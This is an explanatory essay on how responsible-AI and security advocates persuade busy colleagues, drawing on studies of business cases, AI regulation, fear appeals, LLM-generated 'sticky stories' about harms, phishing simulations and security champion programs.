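An offer to reduce effort may be the easiest for managers to accept, though it is hardly an argument. A fairness tool takes less time and expertise to use if it fits into the steps a team already follows and explains what its results mean and what to do about them. According to Deng and colleagues, many tools from universities lack these features because researchers tend to evaluate them away from real deadlines. Some staff go further and present ethics as part of product quality, so that it no longer looks like extra work.

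The familiar business case is that responsible AI supports long-term profit by keeping customers' trust, protecting the brand and lowering the risk of fines and lawsuits. Practitioners in many of the studies said that making this case was one of their main strategies with leadership.

Arguments from customer demand resemble arguments from customer trust, but they have a practical advantage because the revenue at stake is more immediate. Deng and colleagues cite Gutierrez Lopez and Halford (2025) and Schor and colleagues (2024), whose participants said that work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers visibly asked for it. A salesperson can name the client who wants this work and the contract that depends on it, which is impossible for a customer who would have lost trust in three years' time.

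The review records what practitioners recommend but does not rank the four by results. A calculation shows why some are easier to use than others.

### A business case that stalls

Suppose delaying Ruth's launch by two weeks would cost the company $2 million in lost sales. If the defect leads to a public incident, the company will lose $100 million through refunds, legal costs and lost customers. A delay lets the engineers fix the defect, which lowers the probability of an incident from p to q. The expected saving is (p − q) × $100 million, which exceeds the $2 million cost of the delay only if p − q is greater than 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

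| Risk if the team ships now | Risk after the fix | Expected saving | Saving minus cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | $5 million | +$3 million |
| 5% | 1% | $4 million | +$2 million |
| 3% | 1% | $2 million | $0 |
| 2% | 1% | $1 million | −$1 million |

The fix halves the risk in both the top and bottom rows, but the delay makes sense only in the top one. If Ruth tells the product manager only that the fix will halve the risk, she leaves out the starting risk, which the manager needs to know. On these figures, even a perfect fix is not worth the delay if the risk starts below 2%.

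Ruth believes that the fix would lower the risk by 5 points, and the product manager thinks it would lower it by half a point. Waiting would gain the company $3 million if she is right and lose it $1.5 million if the manager is. The company's launch record may not settle the disagreement. Even if it had launched 20 similar features without an incident, there would have been about a 5% chance of that happening with a 14% risk on each launch. To rule out a risk of 2% with the same confidence, the company would need 149 launches in a row without an incident. Few companies have launched that many comparable features, and the early ones would no longer be comparable by the time they had.

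The argument therefore stalls, which favours shipping. The sales team can support its $2 million estimate with last year's figures, and the loss will show up this quarter, while the saving is a guess about something that may never happen. A product manager whose promotion depends on releasing products has little reason to side with Ruth, although the uncertainty is just as much a reason to worry as to relax.

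Ruth can try to restart it by asking whether the risk reduction is above or below 2 points, without trying to agree on the exact figure, and having the product manager put the answer in writing. She can also measure part of the problem. If 1 in 200 summaries on her test accounts quotes a deleted message, and users will request a million summaries a day, the company can expect about 5,000 such quotations daily and would only have to guess whether anyone will make a fuss.

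The best option may be to make the fix cheaper. Perhaps an engineer could switch off summaries in any chat where someone has deleted a message, at a cost of $200,000 in lost use. The fix would then pay for itself if it lowered the risk by more than 0.2 points, and even the product manager's estimate is higher than that. Practitioners probably emphasize reducing effort because, when nobody can agree on the benefit, the cost may be the only part of the calculation that an advocate can change.

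The calculation also leaves out harm that the company would never pay for. The $100 million covers only the company's own losses from an incident. Suppose that users would suffer a further $400 million of harm, in ruined friendships and lost jobs. With everyone's losses included, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.4 percentage points. If the actual reduction is 1 point, an honest business case favors shipping, and an advocate who has argued only from profit has no argument left for the delay.

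### What the law adds

A law can make the company pay for some of that harm. It can also settle arguments about probabilities, because a legal requirement applies whether or not anyone can estimate the benefit. Practitioners often use the law this way. Deng and colleagues report that they describe RAI work as a condition of operating in a regulated market rather than an optional matter of ethics. The justification then applies to the whole company, and colleagues can accept it without sharing the advocate's values.

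Deng and colleagues found that this works particularly well in organizations with established legal and compliance departments, where legal risk already gets attention and money. If Ruth tells a bank's compliance officer that a feature may breach the General Data Protection Regulation, the officer has a procedure for handling the claim and a line to senior management, and may get into trouble for ignoring it. In a startup of 15 people, a founder who hears the same claim has to find a lawyer to learn what it means. According to the review, startups find it harder to support RAI work in general because they are trying to survive. Regulatory inspections, which are why banks and hospitals have large compliance departments, may also make legal threats more believable there.

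A law can help safety advocates before it takes effect. Many of the reviewed studies suggest that companies wrote internal policies, created jobs and set aside money because they expected regulation. The European Union's AI Act gave companies this reason to prepare while it was still pending. Arguments based on expected laws are fragile, though, because leaders lose their reason to prepare if they come to believe the law will be delayed or weakened.

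California's SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for the largest developers of advanced AI. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets the same maximum for a first violation. In a calculation like Ruth's, even a certain fine of $1 million would not justify a delay that costs $2 million. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows much larger fines on providers of general-purpose AI models, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. If every incident led to that fine, the loss from an incident would rise from $100 million to $700 million, and a delay would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by about 0.3 percentage points. Regulators are unlikely to impose the maximum every time, so the real threshold would be higher.

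SB 53 may help advocates more through what it counts as a violation, which includes a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. Suppose a company's framework commits it to running a certain test before every release, and a product team wants to skip it. A safety researcher no longer has to show that the test will prevent a disaster, because she can point out that the company said it would run the test and that state law now holds it to this. At least on paper, this narrows the gap between policy and practice that Meyer and Rowan described. But it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises next time.

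These two state laws don't directly help Ruth, because they concern the most advanced AI developers and her problem is a stored copy of a chat. She would do better with privacy law, which holds the company accountable for what it does with personal data.

### What happens after the manager agrees

Many practitioners dislike the business case even when it works. In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners said that arguments from profit tend to produce superficial compliance and little real change. Metcalf and colleagues (2019) and Mittal and colleagues (2024) describe companies that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations. Hadley and colleagues (2024) found companies that followed ethical practices only where these suited the business. If a manager supports testing because customers are asking about it, that support will probably fade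 when customers start asking about something else.

Arguments from law have the same weakness. Deng and colleagues use the term "symbolic compliance" for adopting committees, documents and reviews that satisfy a regulator without changing the product. They cite Edelman's research, which found that American companies responded to laws against discrimination by building up their personnel departments, and Waldman's later work, which found a similar pattern in privacy. When a law is vague, courts may treat such procedures as evidence that the company took care, so the company has little reason to go further. Ruth's product team complied in roughly this way when it filled in the privacy form.

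Defenders of the business case can reply that a purely moral argument may get no hearing, and so protect no one. Michigan Ross quotes Mayer as warning that moral language without a link to the company's values may backfire by drawing attention to how little the issue has to do with the company's main purpose. In the survey of employees and managers, moral appeals without that link faltered.

Nobody seems to have settled this by following teams that accepted a safety measure for different reasons and checking a few years later which of them still had it. Until someone does, Ruth can choose her argument by how long the agreement has to last. If the engineers stop the feature from reading deleted messages, the fix will stay in the code whatever the product manager's reasons were, so she may as well use the argument that works fastest. But a manager who promises to test every future release has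 to keep that promise every month, often when it is inconvenient, so the manager's reasons matter much more unless Ruth can get the promise turned into a rule.

Ruth can also use more than one argument. The hospital managers tied their issues to goals their superiors already had, and they could still believe in the issues themselves. Mayer advised employees to use moral language more freely but to be a little strategic about it. Ruth might say that the company promised users their deleted messages would disappear, that it is about to break this promise, and that an engineer can prevent it cheaply this week. If she mentions only the cost, her product manager may reasonably conclude that she doesn't object to defects that cost the company nothing.

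## How do advocates describe a risk so that busy people listen?

After choosing her argument, Ruth still has to explain the defect to a product manager who has ten minutes and would rather spend them on the crash. If she begins with how the system stores and refreshes its copies of old chats, the manager will probably stop listening before Ruth reaches the part that matters.

Security staff have the most practice at describing risks to busy people. For some of them, whom researchers call cybersecurity advocates, persuading others to take precautions is a major part of the job. Haney and Lutters (2018) interviewed 28 of these advocates from industry, universities, government and nonprofits for *It's Scary…It's Confusing…It's Dull*. Most had worked in security for more than ten years. The title quotes one advocate's description of how security looks to its audience.

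### Scary, confusing and dull

The advocates believed they had to earn trust before they could change anyone's mind. That takes both tact and technical knowledge, because colleagues soon notice when an expert is guessing. Haney (2019), in slides about the same study, quotes an advocate who tries to help without preaching and to let people know "that they're not stupid". Many employees may expect criticism instead. *'Cyber security is a dark art'* (2022) cites earlier research in which people saw security as a matter of assigning blame. If Ruth opens by asking who approved the stored copy, the product manager will start defending the team.

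The advocates tried to deal with fear by being honest about risks and helping people act on them. One said you have to start with fear, so that people understand there is a problem, and then give them the tools to deal with it. But another preferred to give the full picture only to a short list of people who could "quietly fix it", because it would make everyone else panic.

When technical terms confuse people, advocates can use everyday words instead. The security consultant Brian Honan told GÉANT, which runs a European research network, that when he explained "phishing" to his father, his father replied, "Oh, you mean scams." Ruth could say that if someone deletes a message, the summary may still quote it for up to a month. The advocates also tried to recommend only steps that work, since people follow a lot of security advice just because everyone else seems to. They promoted easy-to-use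 tools as well, because these need less explanation.

Advocates tried to overcome boredom by offering incentives, showing enthusiasm, using several channels and describing what had happened to real people. One advocate called this a kind of manipulation and thought it acceptable when it was for the listener's own good. This is hard to reconcile with the emphasis on trust, and a product manager who found out might object.

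All of this comes from advocates describing their own work. Haney and Lutters did not ask the people they were trying to persuade.

### A year with one security team

*From Compliance to Impact* (Haney and Lutters, 2023) partly fills this gap. Over a year, the same two researchers made 14 visits to a US government agency with about 5,000 staff. They attended six events run by its three-person security awareness team and interviewed the team, two managers and nine other employees. The team had inherited a program that mostly counted how many people finished the annual training. Staff clicked through it without reading so that their supervisors would leave them alone.

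The team tried to make its warnings harder to ignore. When it learned that people did not read email reminders, it devised a half-page card about phishing to leave on every desk after hours, with a sweet. When employees kept sending personal data to their private email accounts, the team's leader put on a Shakespearean hat and performed "To Send or Not to Send" in three acts, while the audience ate popcorn. After each act, the leader explained the problem in plain language and gave people steps to take. Some ideas failed, including a "cyber passport" that visitors could get signed at each table. It failed partly because the prize was a cafeteria gift card.

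Attendance at the half-day security events rose from about 50 to between 200 and 300 after the team took over. Senior managers, who used to give their opening remarks and leave, began to stay to the end. These are good signs of attention, although much of the agency still didn't come. The interviews are weaker evidence because the team chose the nine employees interviewed, and four of them had security jobs.

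### Why fear needs a remedy

The advice to start with fear and then hand over tools matches the extended parallel process model, which the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed in 1992 to explain when frightening messages work. A listener first judges how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They stop paying attention if it seems trivial or remote, but if it seems real, they become afraid and judge whether the remedy works and whether they can carry it out. *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* calls these two judgments perceived threat and perceived efficacy.

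People who believe in the remedy try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. People who don't believe in it try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing down the danger or resisting the message. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* describes this split as the model's core assumption. Ruth's product manager might react the second way to a warning that the feature will betray users' trust and that the company must take privacy more seriously, because the manager can't do anything about it before the launch except worry or find a reason not to. The manager can accept an offer to switch off summaries in chats with deleted messages.

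The largest test of these ideas cited here is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that pooled 248 samples from 127 papers, with about 27,000 participants. Each experiment compared people who received a more frightening message with people who received a less frightening one or none. The more frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the desired direction by 0.29 standard deviations on average. This effect is fairly small. The average person who received the more frightening message ended up ahead of about 61% of the comparison group, instead of the 50% expected with no effect.

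The effect was about twice as large when the message assured people that the remedy works or that they could carry it out (0.43 against 0.21). These figures come from different studies, which may also differ in other ways, but some experiments deliberately varied the remedy. In Wong and Cappella's (2009) experiment on smoking, a threat had no effect on people's intentions when the message gave them little confidence in the remedy (−0.01) and a large effect when it gave them a lot (0.81). Each result comes from almost 280 people. However, Wurtele and Maddux (1987) found a very large effect in a group of 40 who received no assurance at all.

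On average, frightening messages without a remedy worked less well than those with one, but they didn't backfire, contrary to a strong reading of Witte's model. This doesn't show that helpless people respond to fear, because many participants may have already known what to do. Fear can also backfire in particular cases even if it doesn't on average. In a 1966 experiment by Leventhal and Watts, 52 smokers became much less likely to get checked after a more frightening message, even though it included a remedy.

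In 21 samples that compared very frightening messages with moderately frightening ones, the extra fear made no clear difference. Ruth therefore has little to gain by describing an embarrassing leak as a catastrophe. Messages had a clear effect on behaviour when they stressed both the severity of the harm and the listener's own risk, but not when they stressed severity alone.

### How far a launch resembles a vaccination

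Most of this research concerns health. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long-running dispute among health researchers, in which critics such as Kok and colleagues argue that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. One difficulty is that attitudes are easier to change and measure than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one study that measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

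The topic of a message may matter less than one would expect. Tannenbaum and colleagues found about the same effect in the 43 samples that did not concern health (0.31) as in the 202 that did (0.28). The audience may matter more than the topic. The effect was 0.34 in the 145 samples of university students and 0.14 in those of the general public, though the uncertainty ranges for these two figures overlap.

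A more important difference is that a health campaign warns people about harm to their own bodies, while Ruth is warning a manager about harm to strangers. Very little evidence bears on this difference. One experiment in the meta-analysis, Powell (1965), compared threats to the listener, the listener's family and the nation. Only the threat to the family changed attitudes in the desired direction, and each group had fewer than 30 people. The numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, but people may respond to threats to others when those others are close to them. This would be a reason for Ruth to describe one user in some detail before she gives the number of users.

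Remedies can also be harder to carry out at work. Someone afraid of tetanus can get a vaccine, but a product manager afraid of a privacy scandal has to take two engineers off fixing a crash or ask a director to move the launch. The manager may be unable to do either, even if they understand the remedy perfectly. Frightening messages also worked about twice as well for one-time actions (0.43) as for repeated ones (0.21), so they should suit a request for a single fix better than a request to test every release.

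According to *Accessible and Inclusive Cyber Security*, Renaud and Dupuis found that none of the studies of fear appeals in cybersecurity had checked whether people could feasibly do what the message recommended. Until researchers check this, we can't learn much about fear from a failed security warning, because the audience may have had no way to comply.

### Colleagues who see no risk at all

Fear appeals and Shakespeare parodies start from a danger the audience has heard of, but staff who work on responsible AI (RAI) often face coworkers who think the subject has nothing to do with them. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) call these coworkers non-champions in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*. Champions promote RAI because they care about it or because the organization has given them the role. Non-champions meet the same concerns at work but have neither the motivation nor the role.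 Champions are more likely to volunteer for research, so Nahar and colleagues suspected that earlier tests of RAI tools had mostly involved people already interested in the subject.

The researchers' project began inside a technology organization that wanted to spread responsible AI practices. Between April and November 2023, they sat in on three meetings of the governance team, eight meetings of project teams and four working sessions in which a governance team member coached a data scientist. They also interviewed five people and talked informally with two developers. In all, they observed for about 22 hours and wrote more than 50 pages of notes.

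The governance team had written templates, workflows and training modules and patiently coached colleagues, but the data scientists mostly ignored these efforts. One filled in only the parts of a system design template that helped with her immediate task, skipping those on fairness and validation. A developer said she would use the responsible AI (RAI) assessment template only if someone made her. Another team filled it in after the work was over, to show clients that it had complied. RAI came up once in the project meetings, in passing. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

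Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage partly explains why data scientists seemed to think that responsible AI is about race and gender, and that a project with no obvious connection to either has no risks. The data scientists had heard many times about biased hiring tools and biased predictions of who will reoffend. The explanation is conjecture, and the researchers studied one organization, where they could not record anything and did not see everyday work outside the meetings. But the study is a rare record of how colleagues behave when an advocate is in the room, and it suggests that better templates would not have helped much.

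### What makes a story stick

Nahar and colleagues decided to show non-champions stories about harm from their own systems. In one example, a company uses AI to schedule elevator repairs. Because only one employee, David, uses the accessible elevator, the system ranks it low and keeps postponing its maintenance. The elevator eventually breaks down and traps him for hours during the annual shareholder meeting. The system's builders weren't thinking about disability, and their rule of fixing the busiest elevators first sounds sensible.

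The researchers call these "sticky stories", after *Made to Stick*, a popular business book by Chip and Dan Heath. They wanted the stories to have five qualities:

- **Surprise:** the harm is one that the team would not have thought of, so that the story upsets an assumption.
- **Concreteness:** the story has a named person and visible events, which people find easier to picture and remember.
- **Severity:** the harm is bad enough to seem worth acting on.
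- **Relevance:** the harm comes from the listener's own product.
- **Diversity:** a set of stories covers different people and different kinds of harm.

A language model tends to write vague stories when simply asked for them, so the researchers built an eight-step process around it. The user describes the product, its purpose and a typical use, and the process uses a fixed list of harm types, such as unequal access to opportunities. The model then lists people the product affects, including unexpected ones. For a film recommendation system, these might be producers whose income depends on whether it shows their films. The model adds details about each person, such as age and ethnicity, and writes a story for each combination of person and harm.

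The remaining steps remove dull stories. The model makes the stories more surprising by rewriting them with its first attempts as examples of what to avoid. A program sorts the results into ten groups by similarity and picks from the five smallest, which contain the unusual stories. One model makes each story more concrete and severe while another checks the result, with up to three revisions. Finally, a model selects the two most severe stories.

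The researchers compared 120 of these sticky stories with 120 ordinary ones that a model had written from a single request. A language model rated the stories, and the researchers checked its ratings against a person's on 30 of them. It rated 78% of the sticky stories surprising, against 35% of the ordinary ones, and 99% severe, against 68%. It also rated all the sticky stories concrete and almost none of the others, but this is weak evidence because the process had already revised each sticky story until it passed a similar model's review. The sticky stories did worse on relevance, at 89% against 98%, because some were too dramatic to seem connected to the product.

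### What the stories changed

Nahar and colleagues tested the stories on practitioners they recruited through LinkedIn, Twitter and a Slack group for data scientists. They advertised a study of how people evaluate machine learning, without stressing responsible AI, and screened out people with a strong interest in responsible AI. A few champions got in anyway. The results cover 29 people.

Each participant thought aloud about their own project while filling in two parts of Microsoft's responsible AI assessment, which asks who might suffer harm and how. Everyone did the first part without stories. For the second, some saw two ordinary stories about their product and others saw two sticky ones.

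| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first part, no stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second part, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first part | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Harms listed in second part | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in second part | 0.3 | 1.4 |

People who saw ordinary stories skimmed them and spent about as long as before, while those who saw sticky stories took three times as long and added more than four times as many new categories of harm. One participant, who worked on code generation, recorded no harms in the first part and said of responsible AI, "I don't really believe in it, to be honest." They called the stories very implausible, but then conceded that the system might work worse on code from non-English-speaking programmers. The stories made little difference to the five champions, who mostly took the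 task seriously anyway.

The difference in time is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 29 people, but its meaning is less clear. Some of the extra time went on reading, since participants could ask for more stories, and one spent 31 minutes on five of them. Participants may also have picked up new categories of harm from the stories, which were more varied than the ordinary ones. Everyone also talked to a researcher for about an hour, which is more attention than people usually give a form at work.

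The study measured engagement and did not check whether any product changed. Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. The six who had seen sticky stories reported changes such as recruiting a more diverse group of people for data collection, checking labels more strictly and rewriting terms and conditions. The three who had seen ordinary stories reported no concrete changes. This is encouraging, but nobody verified the answers, and people who have made changes are more likely to answer such a survey.

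### Showing the harm instead

A demonstration lets people watch the harm happen instead of having to imagine it, as they would with a story. The simulated phishing exercises at the agency that Haney and Lutters studied come close to a demonstration. Some years after about a dozen employees gave their passwords to real attackers, a contractor was sending staff fake scam emails four times a year and counting how many people clicked on the link. Employees who click learn that they can fall for scams too.

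The share of people who clicked on the fake emails fell. The team's leader wondered whether the emails were too easy to spot, so the team made them more sophisticated, and the rate stayed low. Staff also reported more suspicious emails, fake and real. These results are better evidence than attendance figures because they show what people did. But the rest of the campaign was running at the same time and there was no comparison group, so the exercises may not have caused much of the improvement they measured.

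Exercises that simulate attacks can be contentious. A participant in *Reflective interventions for cybersecurity* reported cutting back on them because the latest UK government guidance did not recommend them. The study also found that regulators' guidance on them was often contradictory.

Red teams, which attack their own organization's systems to find faults, can give a product team a similar experience. If Ruth shows the manager a summary that quotes one of the manager's own deleted messages, the harm is concrete and nobody can call it far-fetched. It also shows the manager that they are personally at risk. Neither Haney and Lutters nor Nahar and colleagues compared a demonstration with a story, so the advantage of a demonstration is an inference. The phishing exercises changed how employees handled their own email, which takes little effort, whereas a product manager convinced by a demonstration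 still has to find engineers to fix the problem.

Demonstrations also work for fewer risks. Ruth can reproduce her defect in a minute, but nobody can demonstrate in a meeting how an elevator falls into disrepair over many months. A demonstration proves that something can happen, but it doesn't show how often it will or why anyone should mind. If the manager's deleted message was about something trivial, such as lunch, Ruth could add a story about someone who deleted a message about a pregnancy and whose colleagues then read it in the summary.

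### Repeated alarms and invented harms

Any of these techniques may lose its effect with repetition. The data scientists whom Nahar and colleagues observed had stopped reacting to famous cases of bias. *Determinants of information security policy compliance* found no significant link between how threatened employees felt and whether they intended to follow security rules. It attributes this to constant alarmist warnings, which people learn to ignore so that they can meet their deadlines. This explanation is plausible, but a missing correlation can have many other causes.

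Experiments on repetition weakly support the same conclusion. In one that Tannenbaum and colleagues include, by Kirscht and Haefner (1973), the effect of a frightening message fell from 0.22 after one exposure to 0.06 after two and −0.10 after three. In another, by Horowitz (1969), it fell from 0.37 to 0.10. Each figure is based on 27 to 60 people, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

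If repetition does weaken a message, it especially weakens sticky stories, because they depend on surprise. Nahar and colleagues suggest building these stories into the checklists and documents that teams use regularly, as recurring reminders. The stories can be new each time, but a team that has read many of them will come to expect the same kind of ending, such as a lawsuit.

Invented harms also tend to be disasters that a sceptical engineer can dismiss, because the process picks the most severe stories it can find without estimating how likely they are. One participant who saw sticky stories called one of them "a little far-fetched", though the same person then connected it to a personal experience of harassment. A far-fetched story is a bigger problem for an advocate than for researchers running an experiment, because the advocate has to return to the same engineers with real defects.

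Frightened people may also turn on the person who frightened them. *Appeal to fear in health care* traces this observation to Janis and Feshbach, who in 1953 described aggression towards the communicator as one of three defensive reactions. A messenger whom people distrust also has less effect. In a 1975 experiment by Fukada on syphilis testing, which Tannenbaum and colleagues also include, a frightening message from a credible source had an effect of 0.58 even without assurance about the remedy. The same kind of message from a source with low credibility had an effect of 0.31 with the assurance and −0.19 without it. A smaller study by de Hoog and colleagues (2008) found no such advantage for credible sources. Still, Fukada's result supports the advocates who put trust first, and suggests that an advocate who exaggerates once may be less persuasive in every later conversation.

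Ruth can avoid most of this risk. She can begin with a summary she has actually seen and say how often the defect occurred on her test accounts. When she moves on to the pregnancy example, she can tell the manager that she made it up.

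## Do champions inside product teams extend an advocate's reach?

Even if Ruth describes her defect perfectly, she has only reached one product manager. Her company may have 50 other product teams, and she can't sit in all their meetings. To reach more teams, many companies recruit champions for security, privacy or responsible AI inside them. The idea comes from research on innovation. *Privacy Champions in Software Teams* (Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea, 2021) quotes that research's claim that a radical "new idea either finds a champion or dies".

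### How a champion program works

A champion program appoints developers as security leaders for their team, region or technology, according to the *BSIMM14 Report* (2023) from Black Duck, a security company that assesses such programs. The champions keep their ordinary jobs, while a central team trains them and answers their questions.

The central team can ask for volunteers, have managers appoint people, or look for developers who are already interested. DZone's *Building Security Champions*, a guide for practitioners, advises getting the candidate's manager on board so that the champion doesn't have to fight for permission to help. The guide also describes the role as extra work on top of a regular job, so a manager who agrees to it should set aside hours for it and keep them free of other tasks.

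In *Secure Software Engineering in the Financial Services* (2021), practitioners describe the champion as the first person developers ask about security. Champions also review code and keep in touch with the central team. Equinor, a Norwegian energy company, asks new champions to get security onto their team's agenda and gives them a shared Slack channel, according to its *Onboarding for new Security Champions*. At Bouvet, a consultancy, some regional offices hold regular meetings for champions and arrange courses and lectures. Bouvet's *Security Champion* handbook notes that the company mainly sells competence, so it has a commercial reason to want more champions.

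The program also needs a way for champions to escalate problems, because a champion works for the same manager as everyone else on the team. Suppose Omar, an engineer, is the chat team's privacy champion. If he notices that the summaries quote deleted messages and the product manager puts off the fix, he has to be able to tell Ruth without seeming to go behind the manager's back. The company could agree in advance that champions report any exposure of deleted data to the central team within a day, so that Omar would be following a procedure instead of making a complaint.

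Omar's main advantage over Ruth is that he was there months earlier, when the team decided to read from the stored copy and could still have changed the design in an afternoon. But he may also be one of the two engineers fixing the crash.

### What 200 part-time champions add up to

Suppose Ruth's company recruits 200 champions, who each give 10% of their time, or half a day a week. Together they supply as much time as 20 full-time staff. If the central privacy team has five people, the program seems to have expanded it to the equivalent of 25, five times its original size.

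Some of that time goes into running the program. A champion who works 220 days a year is expected to give the program 22 days. Suppose each champion spends three of those 22 days in meetings with other champions, a quarter of the champions leave every year, and each replacement needs five days of training.

| | Days a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Time promised | 4,400 | 20 |
| Time left after meetings and training | 3,550 | 16 |
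| Time left if champions get only half of what their managers promised | 1,350 | 6 |

Meetings take 600 days and training takes 250, however busy the champions are, so losing half of the promised time removes more than 60% of the useful work. The central team also has to support the champions. If each needs half a day of help every quarter, that takes 400 days a year, more than a third of the time Ruth and her four colleagues have.

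The 130 firms in Black Duck's 2023 data had about 3,600 people in central software security teams and 7,500 champions, for about 270,000 developers. If each champion gave 10% of their time, together they would add the equivalent of 750 full-time staff, about a fifth the size of the central teams. The median firm with champions had 40 of them, the equivalent of four full-time staff under the same assumption.

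This suggests that companies should value champions more for their position inside a team than for the hours they contribute. A specialist who visits each team once a quarter will miss most of the conversations in which engineers decide what data to keep. But a champion who spends half a day a week on the role will not learn much about unusual attacks.

### What privacy champions say works

Tahaei and colleagues interviewed 12 people in software teams about their experience of promoting privacy there. The interviews took place in summer 2020 and averaged 36 minutes. The researchers looked for candidates through nominations and referrals because they wanted champions whom others recognised. Eight of the 12 had an official title or role in privacy or security, so they were probably better placed than an ordinary engineer who volunteers.

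Ten of them gave personal reasons for the work, such as a belief in privacy as a human right or sympathy for users. Edward Snowden's revelations about government surveillance had inspired one. Eight also mentioned the company's interests, such as the risk that customers would avoid a new technology that frightened them. Only one mentioned a tangible reward.

They named these obstacles:

| Obstacle | Champions who raised it (of 12) |
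|---|---|
| Indifference or hostility to privacy | 11 |
| Competing priorities, such as deadlines and performance | 9 |
| No agreed standards or measures | 8 |
| Technical difficulty | 6 |
| Poor communication between engineers, managers and lawyers | 5 |

Small differences between these counts mean little, because a champion may have faced an obstacle without mentioning it, and the two researchers who coded the interviews sometimes classified the same remark differently. But nearly all the champions met colleagues who didn't care, which is striking given that most champions had some official standing.

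The lack of metrics made it harder for champions to win an argument for more time. One company wanted to protect users by hiding each one in a group of similar people, but could not decide whether the group needed three people or 100. A champion's standing in the team also mattered. One woman said that colleagues sometimes overlooked her in meetings, which she put down mainly to her gender. She had to send her opinions to her director, who raised them for her. Tahaei and colleagues point out that this is inefficient, and also unfair because she doesn't get the credit.

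All 12 champions considered the company's culture essential, and ten relied on conversation, much of it informal, to influence it. One watched the company's Slack channels for talk about privacy and tried to join in "without steamrollering everything". Managers could help by speaking publicly about privacy. Another champion recommended that the chief executive, the chief legal officer and the head of product all tell staff that it matters.

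Ten champions also recommended raising privacy in design and code reviews, where engineers already expect criticism and have set aside time for it. Some preferred to raise it before anyone writes code, because a team that has finished a feature moves on to the next one. They found open questions more useful than checklists. One champion asked what user data goes through a service and what someone could learn about the user from it. Asking the first question would have led the chat team to its stored copies, which the privacy form did not mention.

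Reviews seemed to teach engineers more than general training did, because they dealt with the engineers' own work. One champion had seen people look at a plan for storing data and realise that they didn't need the sensitive part. New employees, by contrast, got little from privacy training in their first weeks, when they did not yet know what they would be building. Another champion's group rewarded teams that had worked with it on a design by asking them for less paperwork in the privacy audit.

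The champions advised against shaming developers. This advice seems to come mainly from one interviewee, who said punishment makes teams defensive and secretive about their problems. Compulsory training for a team that has made a mistake can also feel like punishment, so this champion preferred to offer the team's leader a session built around the team's own product. Tahaei and colleagues note that earlier research on security champions reached a different conclusion about punishment. The advice is plausible, especially for an advocate who depends on people volunteering bad news, but the interviews don't test it.

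The champions disagreed about enforcement. One thought that developers always choose the easy solution and said of privacy that "unless it's enforced, it's just extra work". Another warned that if nobody explains the reasons for a rule, developers treat it as a "box-ticking exercise". This is checkbox compliance, completing a required safety step with the least possible effort and thought. The two views are compatible, because enforcement may determine whether a team does the step, while explanation affects how well the team does it. Ruth's company enforced its privacy form and still missed the defect. If Omar had sat down with the team and explained what the form was for, someone might have mentioned the stored copies.

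When the researchers asked the champions how they knew a strategy worked, eight said that developers found it useful, and eight looked for effects on users or on developers' decisions and attitudes. One reported "a lot less fights" with engineers after his group began reviewing specifications earlier and more consistently. The designs may have improved, or people may only have argued about them sooner. The researchers did not interview the developers, who might have judged the strategies differently.

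### Volunteers and appointees

In a Norwegian study, *Facilitating Security Champions in Software Projects*, Nguyen-Duc, Cruzes and colleagues (2023) surveyed 73 security champions at Visma, a large software company, and interviewed 11 people. They found that champions who had volunteered differed notably from those who had been appointed in their motivation and tasks. They also reported difficulties with onboarding, communication and training.

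A company that relies on volunteers gets champions who care, but they may not be on the teams that need them. Tahaei and colleagues suspect that privacy champions gather in a few privacy-minded companies because they look for employers who share their values. The same may happen within a company. If Ruth asks for volunteers from 50 teams, she may get five from the team that builds encryption tools and none from the one that sells advertising.

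Appointing someone in every team closes those gaps, but the job may go to someone who isn't committed to it, like the developer in Nahar and colleagues' study who would fill in an assessment only if someone made her. Ruth could start with volunteers and ask managers to appoint people only in teams where no one volunteers. She should expect to give the appointees more help, since they didn't ask for the work.

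The other study comes from SINTEF, a research institute, and shares an author with the first. In *Care and Feeding of Your Security Champion*, Jaatun and Cruzes (2021) argue that software teams often neglect security because they give it low priority or don't see how it improves their project. They suggest that in many teams a security practice is an innovation and needs someone to promote it. Every developer should know the basics, but the team also needs "someone to lean on when the ride gets rough". In their case study, they propose steps for establishing and maintaining the role. Maintenance is easier to forget, since a company can announce champions quickly but may not notice when many of them stop doing the work.

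### What the largest data set shows

Since 2008, assessors have collected data on software security programs for the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM). They interview about 20 people at each firm and record which activities on a standard list the firm carries out, such as reviewing code automatically or training new staff. The firm's score is the number of activities credited, out of 126 in the 2023 edition.

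In *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, Weir, Migues and Williams analysed 322 assessments of 211 companies over 12 years. Migues helped create the model used in the assessments and worked for the company that ran it. In the latest assessment of each company, the median central team had six people, and the median number of champions was zero. Only the top tenth of companies had 78 or more champions.

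The researchers found that companies with more security specialists, champions and central staff combined, carried out more of the activities that central teams are responsible for. The correlation was 0.69, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They used the logarithm of the number of specialists, so going from 10 to 100 counts the same as going from 100 to 1,000. When they counted only central staff, the correlation was 0.56.

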